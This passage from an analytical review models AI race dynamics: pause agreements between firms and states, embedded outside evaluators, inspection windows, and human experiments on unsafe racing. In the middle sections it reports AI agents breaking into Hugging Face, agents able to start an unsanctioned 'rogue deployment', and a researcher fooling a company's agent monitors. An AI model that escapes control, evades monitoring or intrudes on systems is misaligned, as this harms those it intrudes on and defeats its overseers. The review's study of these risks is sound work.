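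At a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.4, twice the limit, secret racing is worth 0.42 and pacing 0.40, so the slowdown fails.

These units are hard to compare with a real release schedule. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a lag of 0.20 would be about six years, but full-speed progress would then raise a developer's profits by less than 7 per cent a year. Suppose instead that a year of full-speed progress raises the logarithm of a developer's own profit by 1 and lowers that of its rival's profit by 0.95, with the same discount rate and g still 1/2. The longest tolerable lag is then about seven and a half months at a hazard of 5 per cent a year, and 19 months at 10 per cent. If profits responded about twice as strongly to progress (2 and 1.95), the longest tolerable lag at the 5 per cent hazard would fall to about three and a half months. In a fast and very competitive industry, a lag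 of a few months can therefore break a slowdown.

Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is very high, because a developer that slows down alone can't hold back a rival that is level with it and races. A shorter lag makes pacing possible, but developers will pace only if they expect each other to. A shorter lag does no harm here, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news could destroy a joint stop.

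The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose well before the model's final version, the one outside evaluators have usually tested. If internal models are dangerous, a developer that cheats faces some of the danger before it earns anything, so it has less reason to cheat. But its rival faces the same danger without knowing it has a reason to respond.

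### What METR saw inside four companies

Fudenberg and Koh cite the *Frontier Risk Report* as evidence of the gap between internal and released models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published it on 19 May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them.

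METR obtained this access by agreement. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped negotiate the terms, describes technical access to each company's models, a review of confidential information about capabilities, alignment and control, and a private report for each company.

METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

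A rival could learn from this roughly what the best internal agents could do, but little about which company was ahead or how fast it was moving. METR's summary gives its main conclusions for the companies as a group and gives no figure for the time between building a model and releasing it. METR depended on the companies for much of its evidence, including incident reports and statements about how they had trained their models, but it could test some claims directly. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents.

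The report covered February and March, so its evidence was seven to 15 weeks old when it was published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October. A developer that began racing in April could have gone four months without being covered by either exercise, longer than the three-and-a-half-month limit in the faster example above.

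### From occasional visits to employee-like access

Until the autumn of 2026, companies decided case by case what outside evaluators could see and publish. In June, for example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the results.

Amodei proposed a closer arrangement on 12 September, as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI development. Evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wondered whether the companies agreed on what such oversight meant.

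Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

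OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. By early December the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
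| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons risks | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model behaviour and adversarial testing | Early stage, more limited access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine control | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to records and versions from that run |
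| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team can speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that they are short and that assessors can't read the company's internal chat. He also reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge. METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer to the original idea.

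### What an evaluator would have to tell a rival

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or even eliminate the lag. In their model, however, the lag shortens only when the rival learns about internal progress, so an evaluator that sees a developer speeding up but keeps this confidential would not shorten it.

Existing arrangements keep much of the relevant information confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power and training among the commercially sensitive topics it can't discuss publicly. Evaluators may examine such information and then publish their evidence and conclusions about risk. But how much computing power a company is using, and for what, is some of the best evidence of how fast it is moving. METR might therefore know that Anthropic had sped up without OpenAI knowing. At OpenAI, according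 to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the ones a rival can't see for itself.

Another difficulty is that all four assessments at OpenAI cover how models behave or how well the company tests and monitors them, rather than how fast it develops them. A developer could therefore pass all four while racing, or fail while keeping to a safe pace. METR's access at OpenAI is also limited to one training run, so METR can't rule out faster progress elsewhere in the company.

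METR has proposed studying how much AI automation is accelerating capability growth inside a company, which is closer to what the model requires. It has already done related work at Anthropic. METR's *Updates* lists a review, published on 5 November, of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. A rival relying on that review for news would have been at least nine weeks behind.

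Evaluators also need time to analyze what they find. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo Research plans two reports from its four-month pilot, which is too few to keep a rival regularly informed of OpenAI's progress. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a report that takes three months doesn't shorten the lag.

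The rival must also believe the evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the first evaluator Anthropic named, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture's work may be sound, but OpenAI would have reason to discount a reassuring report from its rival's business partner. METR is more credible because it takes no payment for its assessments.

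Even an incomplete report can be informative if readers know what is missing. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. A rival that read about repeated refusals concerning a new training run would have grounds for suspicion, though the company might be honest and only protecting a trade secret.

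### The case for secrecy

Even if they aren't cheating, the companies have reason to keep their progress private, because evaluators could carry valuable methods to a competitor. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such bar can't apply to whole organisations. If it applied to individuals, no one person could compare the two companies from the inside.

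Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with detailed knowledge of several companies' internal models would be a much more attractive target. Anthropic also says that malicious actors could use some of the information relevant to its safety work.

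In the one-shot races, developers that learned they were equally strong often took fewer precautions, which is another argument for secrecy. That argument is weaker when developers can respond to each other. But if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the companies would gain nothing by giving up their secrets.

Companies can partly address the practical objections by controlling how evaluators work. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's hardware, and OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure site and "cool off periods" to deal with conflicts of interest. These measures protect the information an evaluator sees, but leave open how much of it the rival should receive.

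A rival needs far less information for that than an evaluator does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it has to know only how capable the other developer's internal models are, not how they work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. A developer could make a similar claim about speed, for example that none of its internal models exceeds an agreed level of capability. If an evaluator could check this every month and announce within days whether it was true, the lag would fall to about five weeks, and the rival would learn nothing about methods or architecture.

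Some commercial information would still leak, since competitors could learn something about the developer's next product even from a yes or no. The evaluator would also need enough access to be sure the developer had no better model elsewhere. And the two companies would first have to agree on a limit and on a way to measure capability, which none of the assessments at OpenAI or Anthropic has yet required.

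## Agreements between rival states: the gap, the prize and growing computing power

No court can enforce a treaty between two great powers the way it can enforce a contract between two companies. Their agreement lasts only while each side would rather keep it than break it. One state also usually has better AI or more chips than the other, and it must decide what to offer the rival that is behind.

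In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest offering knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

### Sharing knowledge with the state that is behind

The model has two states, one of which starts with more knowledge of AI. In each round, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some point that neither state can predict, a discovery will amount to "transformative AI". In every later round, the state that reached it first gains and the other loses. Until then, discoveries bring ordinary benefits. The states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, and the leader keeps all the benefit of any that only it has.

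Under the proposed agreement, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the agreement ends for good and they go back to competing. The leader can pursue transformative AI without competition from the laggard, and the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research. Both also avoid the accidents that the laggard would have caused.

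The leader could offer money instead, but its promise might not be credible. While the laggard stands still, the leader pulls further ahead. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it wouldn't race even if the payments stopped, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing a little earlier, while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first payment, so the agreement fails. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race. Shared knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has something to lose by breaking its promise.

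Payments can work when discoveries are rare, because the leader might go on paying for long enough to satisfy the laggard. Stafford and Trager also find conditions under which only payments succeed. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any agreement if ordinary discoveries bring little benefit. If they bring more, it keeps going however far behind it is, and whether an agreement is possible can then depend on the size of the gap.

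In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research succeeds in 40 per cent of rounds, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. After a transformative discovery, the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. An ordinary discovery that both states have is worth 0.45 a round to each, or about 8.6 in total after discounting. A laggard with no hope of winning would still do research, because a 40 per cent chance of an ordinary discovery is worth 3.4, while the research and its expected accidents reduce its payoff by only 1.25.

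The leader gives up the same 8.6 when it shares a discovery that only it had. If the laggard can't overtake it, the leader loses only about 6.4 from the extra accidents and competition that follow breaking the agreement, so it stops sharing. It will share only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its chance of winning, but a laggard that is very close prefers to race for the prize.

| Gap at the start | Laggard | Leader |
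|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts the agreement | Would share |
| 3 or more | Accepts the agreement | Prefers to stop sharing |

With these figures, an agreement is possible only when the gap is two discoveries, though other figures give a wider range. The stakes must also be high. If losing the race means a loss of 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard accepts the agreement whatever the gap, but the leader never fears defeat enough to share.

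In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could slow down and speed up again, and cooperation was easiest when they were level. But the agreement between states reserves the final prize for the leader, so a rival that is nearly level has too much to lose by signing.

The agreement also leaves the leader's own speed unchanged, so it would do little about a danger that came mainly from the leader. Stafford and Trager expect that removing the other racer would ease the pressure on the leader to cut corners, but their model doesn't include this effect, because its states choose only whether to do research, not how carefully. The model also assumes that transformative AI itself carries no risk of disaster.

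### Cheating, and the nuclear precedent

Either state might cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager first consider a laggard that does research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. The laggard can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. They find that the agreement can survive without any inspection of the laggard if it would lose more than it gained from secret research, for example because transformative AI is many rounds away or accidents are likely or very harmful.

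If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can no longer tell whether the leader has something new to share, so the leader must hand over one discovery every few rounds, whatever its progress. This can also work, but an honest leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, so the agreement collapses.

The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries without nuclear weapons refused to accept a permanent disadvantage without getting something in return. The final treaty guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Several of these countries could have built a bomb within about ten years, which was soon enough to worry the superpowers,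 but a bomb would still have been hard for them to build.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but not conclusive. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they received civilian nuclear help, and less likely to start a weapons programme if they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But some of those that joined may never have wanted the bomb, and security guarantees from the superpowers also mattered. The technology that countries gave up already existed, whereas an AI laggard would have to let its rival be the first to own a technology whose power nobody yet knows.

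### When being second looks worse than a disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Two states can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system works and produces a value of V, of which the loser receives a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The two payoffs are

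first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state is first or second, so it doesn't affect which the state prefers. The state prefers to be first whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. Suppose the system has an even chance of working, V is 60, I is 10, and the loser gets nothing.

| Outcome for a state | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
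|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −30 | −480 |
| Its rival deploys first | −50 | −500 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Being first is worth 20 more than being second in both columns. Each state therefore deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, as firms did in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' crowded market. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". When the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the region runs from a V of 20, above which being first is better than being second, to 120, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. When the loss is 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020. A greater loss raises the value at which deployment is worthwhile, but states still deploy at any value above 20.

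Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival does too, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AGI race, a state that holds back still suffers any catastrophe its rival causes.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance, deploying first reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. This lowers the expected loss by 10 if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and by 100 if it would cause a loss of 1,000. The worse a catastrophe would be, the sooner the state deploys. If both states consider themselves the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong.

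### Verification and the final stage

Tan expects verification to help early in the race. If inspections prove that a rival is years from deployment, the leader has nothing to fear from waiting and can work on safety until deployment is worthwhile in itself. Near the end, the same inspections could show a lagging state that its rival is about to deploy, and the laggard might then rush out an unsafe system to avoid being dominated. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a one-shot race also suggested that openness does more harm as the goal gets closer. However, Tan argues this only informally. Tan's equations compare two payoffs at the moment of deployment and don't include inspections or doubts about the rival's progress.

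The proposed remedy is to share the prize. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives at least 45 per cent of the value. If the loss is 1,000, the share must be 49.5 per cent. But a state that had just gained the power to dominate its rival would have little reason to hand over almost half of the gains. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader stops compensating its rival for the same reason once the rival is too weak to threaten it. The promise to share would therefore need some guarantee that the winner couldn't cancel.

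Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a state loses if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. For the state to be as cautious as the two states would jointly want, the deposit must carry the same expected penalty as a fine of twice one state's loss from the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit that large for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

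### Is the rival certain to race?

Tan's calculation does not use the last row of the table, in which neither state deploys. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way. RAND's model gives a more hopeful answer, according to Tan, because in it countries are still deciding whether to start racing.

Suppose a state thinks that if it waits, its rival will also wait with probability q. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, waiting has an expected payoff of −50(1 − q) and deploying has one of −30, so waiting is better when q is at least 40 per cent. If the loss is 1,000, that threshold falls to 4 per cent. As in RAND's model, a worse catastrophe reduces the trust that a state needs in order to wait.

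Even a rival that is certain to deploy may do so later if it isn't being chased. If the delay gave researchers time to raise the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, being second would be worth −40 when a catastrophe is worth −100, and −400 when it is worth −1,000. The state would still deploy first in the milder case, because being first is worth −30, but in the severe case it would do better to wait. The harm from a catastrophe is irrelevant to the decision only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system.

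In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is generally not in a state's interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then lower the value for each state when both race from 2 to 1, because haste increases the risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war. For example, AI that could locate nuclear submarines might tempt a state to strike first, and a race would leave governments less time to agree on limits.

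They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first state to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. It might need a long lead, which is hard to keep when a well-funded state can steal AI models. A state that feared domination might also sabotage its rival's data centres or attack them with missiles. Very rapid progress could give one state a longer lead, but would also make that state more likely to lose control of its own systems.

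They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet on these figures, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 3q from holding back and 1 + 2q from racing. Racing is therefore better unless the state is certain that its rival will hold back, in which case the two options are equal. Their conclusion depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared work on safety and on preventing misuse. If these raised the value of holding back together from 3 to 4, holding back would be at least as good as racing for a state that was at least 50 per cent confident its rival would hold back too.

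Much of the disagreement with Tan stems from two assumptions. The first is about how much of the value the loser keeps. In the example above, if theft and imitation left the second state with 40 per cent of the value, deploying first would be worth −42 and coming second −38, so neither state would hurry to deploy. The prospect of missile attacks on data centres is another reason to think the prize is small, though a less comforting one.

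The second assumption is about whether a state can influence its rival. Tan analyses the case where the rival is certain to race whatever happens. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do in that case, but argues that it is unrealistic, because a state that races convinces its rival to race too. As evidence, the paper claims that the United States and China were not yet in a full race in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between the two countries. That evidence could soon be out of date, but the point about influence would still apply after a race had begun, as long as either side could slow down.

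States might also restrain each other with threats. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) proposed a system of deterrence in which each state would sabotage or attack any project that came close to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt this proposal, since an attack on a data centre could start a wider war and the threat would weaken over time. As chips and algorithms improve, a state can train the same system in a smaller, less conspicuous data centre.

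### Why a pause gets harder to protect

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar time limit on agreements that rely on inspection. In its model, the leader is six months ahead of the follower. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy as it caught up, so it would need 12 months to draw level. As in Gan's work on regulating a single lab, these figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

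If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. The leader can reduce this risk to 29 per cent by pausing alone for 12 months and working on safety, but a longer pause would let the follower overtake. Some forms of restraint by one country increase the risk. A monthly limit on risk, for example, reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if the follower is ignored. But it slows the leader just before the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with weaker precautions. If the follower keeps racing, the combined risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent.

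A joint pause of 36 months reduces the chance of a catastrophe to 2.3 per cent. Both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research, so they are much better prepared when development resumes. This figure depends on the assumption that the first country to complete the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending against its systems. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 per cent.

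During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower's AI doesn't improve, but the follower could catch up faster if it started to cheat. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time, which Gan calls the response window.

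### What the countries will pay for monitoring

To find out whether the pause can last, Gan gives each country the following payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival cheats | 0.6 |

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both bear the burden of monitoring, and each then decides whether to cheat. If inspectors discover cheating within the response window, the cheater's rival restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

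Deterring cheating requires a 32 per cent chance of discovering it within the window. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, this takes inspections that would discover a cheat after about 31 months on average. They reduce each country's payoff by 0.86. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so both countries are willing to accept them. As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to have the same chance of discovery, and the inspections reduce payoffs further. At 6.9 months, they use up the whole 1.5. The follower's window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

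The next table gives the last month in which the countries would support the pause. The delay is the time the leader needs to restart after it discovers cheating.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

The model stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, because too little time is left for a rival that cheats to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

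Monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme in time would deter a rational government from cheating, but 68 per cent of any secret programmes would still succeed. That would matter if a government cheated because it had misjudged its chances or its interests. Inspections that caught nine cheats out of ten in time would impose a loss of about 5.2 on each country at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

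These payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but notes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can endanger a country. If inspectors learned things that helped a rival steal or attack AI systems, monitoring would do more harm than Gan counts and the agreement would end sooner. Even when the countries can sustain the pause, racing by both is also an equilibrium, so the pause still depends on each expecting the other to comply.

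### A threat that is too dangerous to carry out

Monitoring deters a state from cheating only if its rival would resume racing in response. With the payoffs above, the rival would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But these payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe from a race and 10 per cent from a pause, and the scenario itself puts the risk from a race much higher.

When Gan uses the scenario's risk figures of 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for the pause, the threat to restart fails at first. Restarting would regain the country's share of strategic control, which is worth 2 if the country survives. Its chance of survival is 20 per cent, so the average gain is only 0.4. That is less than the 0.6 it would lose by restarting rather than waiting, even before counting any additional danger. A country that discovered cheating would therefore do nothing. Its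 rival knows this, so even perfect monitoring would not deter the rival from cheating.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart the race becomes credible. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the countries can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4, when the shrinking window makes it too expensive. But for roughly the first six months, they would have to keep to the pause without a credible threat to protect it.

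In a milder version of the scenario, a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. A threat to restart the race is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain less from avoiding a race, so they will pay less for monitoring.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Cost of monitoring | Months in which the pause can be sustained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Baseline | 6.1 to 10.4 |
| 28% | Baseline | 0 to 0.1 |
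| 28% | Half the baseline | 0 to 5.3 |

In Gan's game, a country that restarts commits itself to the whole dangerous race, whereas a firm that fell behind in Fudenberg and Koh's model could stop racing once it caught up. An agreement that allowed a limited response, such as a short period of catching up, might work at levels of danger where the threat of a full restart isn't credible.

### Rivals that are closer together

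The follower in the main example has far less computing power for its own research than the leader, and depends heavily on copying the leader. Gan also considers countries that are more alike, using the original payoffs and the baseline cost of monitoring.

| The two countries | Response window at the start | Last month of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, mostly copying | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
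| Follower six months behind, equal computing power | 4.4 months | Never |
| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Level, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | 22.8 |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up so quickly that deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries could then start an agreement only if monitoring were cheaper, and half the baseline cost would be enough. If the countries are level, one that cheats with a secret programme moves ahead at once. Whether they can agree then depends on how long a lead must be before the other side can no longer catch up. Tan's winner-takes-all race is close to the worst case, in which a very short lead decides the outcome.

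The countries must also have similar amounts to gain. If the leader could expect to win 60 instead of 50 per cent of strategic control in an open race, the follower would get less out of both the race and the pause, and a successful breakout would tempt it more. The agreement would then end after 2.9 months instead of 18.9.

The main example is also weak in how it defines a decisive lead. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes the leader's paused systems. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still complete the transition first, in month 39.6, because it has more computing power. The follower would gain much by cheating only if a temporary lead were valuable, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme. If only finishing first mattered, the agreement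 could last longer than the table suggests.

### Slowing the clock

The countries could make the agreement last longer by sharing safety work more equally. In the main example, the follower does less effective safety research than the leader. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader, and inspectors could confirm that it did, the pause would be safer and each country would have more to lose by cheating. Gan calculates that the agreement would then last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, if checking the safety research added little to the cost.

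The growth rate of computing power has a larger effect. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would end after 10.9 months. Gan takes this growth as given, but the response window shrinks during the pause only because both countries keep adding computing power. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of the limits in these examples. Inspectors would count each country's chips, which would make a secret programme easier to find. To keep the response window from shrinking, the two countries would also have to limit how many chips they add.

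## Experiments with people and language models in a simulated race

In the models discussed so far, developers are assumed to work out the best course and follow it. Two experiments tested how players actually behave as rival companies in a simple race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran the race with people, and Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran it with language models under the same rules.

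### The rules, and a short race

In every round, two players choose at the same moment between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a few points:

| A player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last. When it ends, the player with more steps wins 100 points. If the players are tied, each gets 50.

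The penalty for unsafe development comes at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe. Tied players each face this risk too. A loser faces none and keeps its points from the rounds.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and the race ends after five rounds. If companies A and B always choose safe, each gets 5 points from the rounds and half the prize, or 55 in all. If B chooses unsafe just once, it finishes half a step ahead and gets 106.4 points if it avoids a setback. Its chance of a setback is a fifth of 60 per cent, or 12 per cent, so it gets 0.88 × 106.4 = 93.6 points on average. A gets 4.6 points.

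| Unsafe choices in five rounds | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 55 |
| One by B | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| One by each, in different rounds | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Two by A and one by B, all in different rounds | 81.6 | 5.6 |
| All five by both | 24 | 24 |

One unsafe choice adds little risk and can decide the race, but if two players keep responding to each other's unsafe choices with more of their own, both end up much worse off. The maximum risk has little effect on the value of the first unsafe choice. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, B's single unsafe choice would be worth 87.2 points.

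Fernández Domingos and Han also calculate what happens over a race of average length if each player sticks to one choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. The other two rows are coordination games. At 60 per cent, a player does better by being safe only if it is at least about 68 per cent confident that its rival will be safe too. At 90 per cent, it needs to be only 3 per cent confident.

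But a rival that can change its choice between rounds does better against a player who is always safe by choosing unsafe once and winning by half a step. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that unconditional safety is never an equilibrium once they add strategies that copy the rival's last choice. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium in their small set of strategies is for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

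### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people with an average age of 28.5, of whom 44 per cent were South African and 11 per cent Polish. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. After each round, both players could see each other's choices, points, progress and accumulated risk of a setback.

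From the second round onwards, people chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. A caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages are clear. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no sign of this. They added the 10 per cent version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the 10 per cent version and the others was no longer statistically significant.

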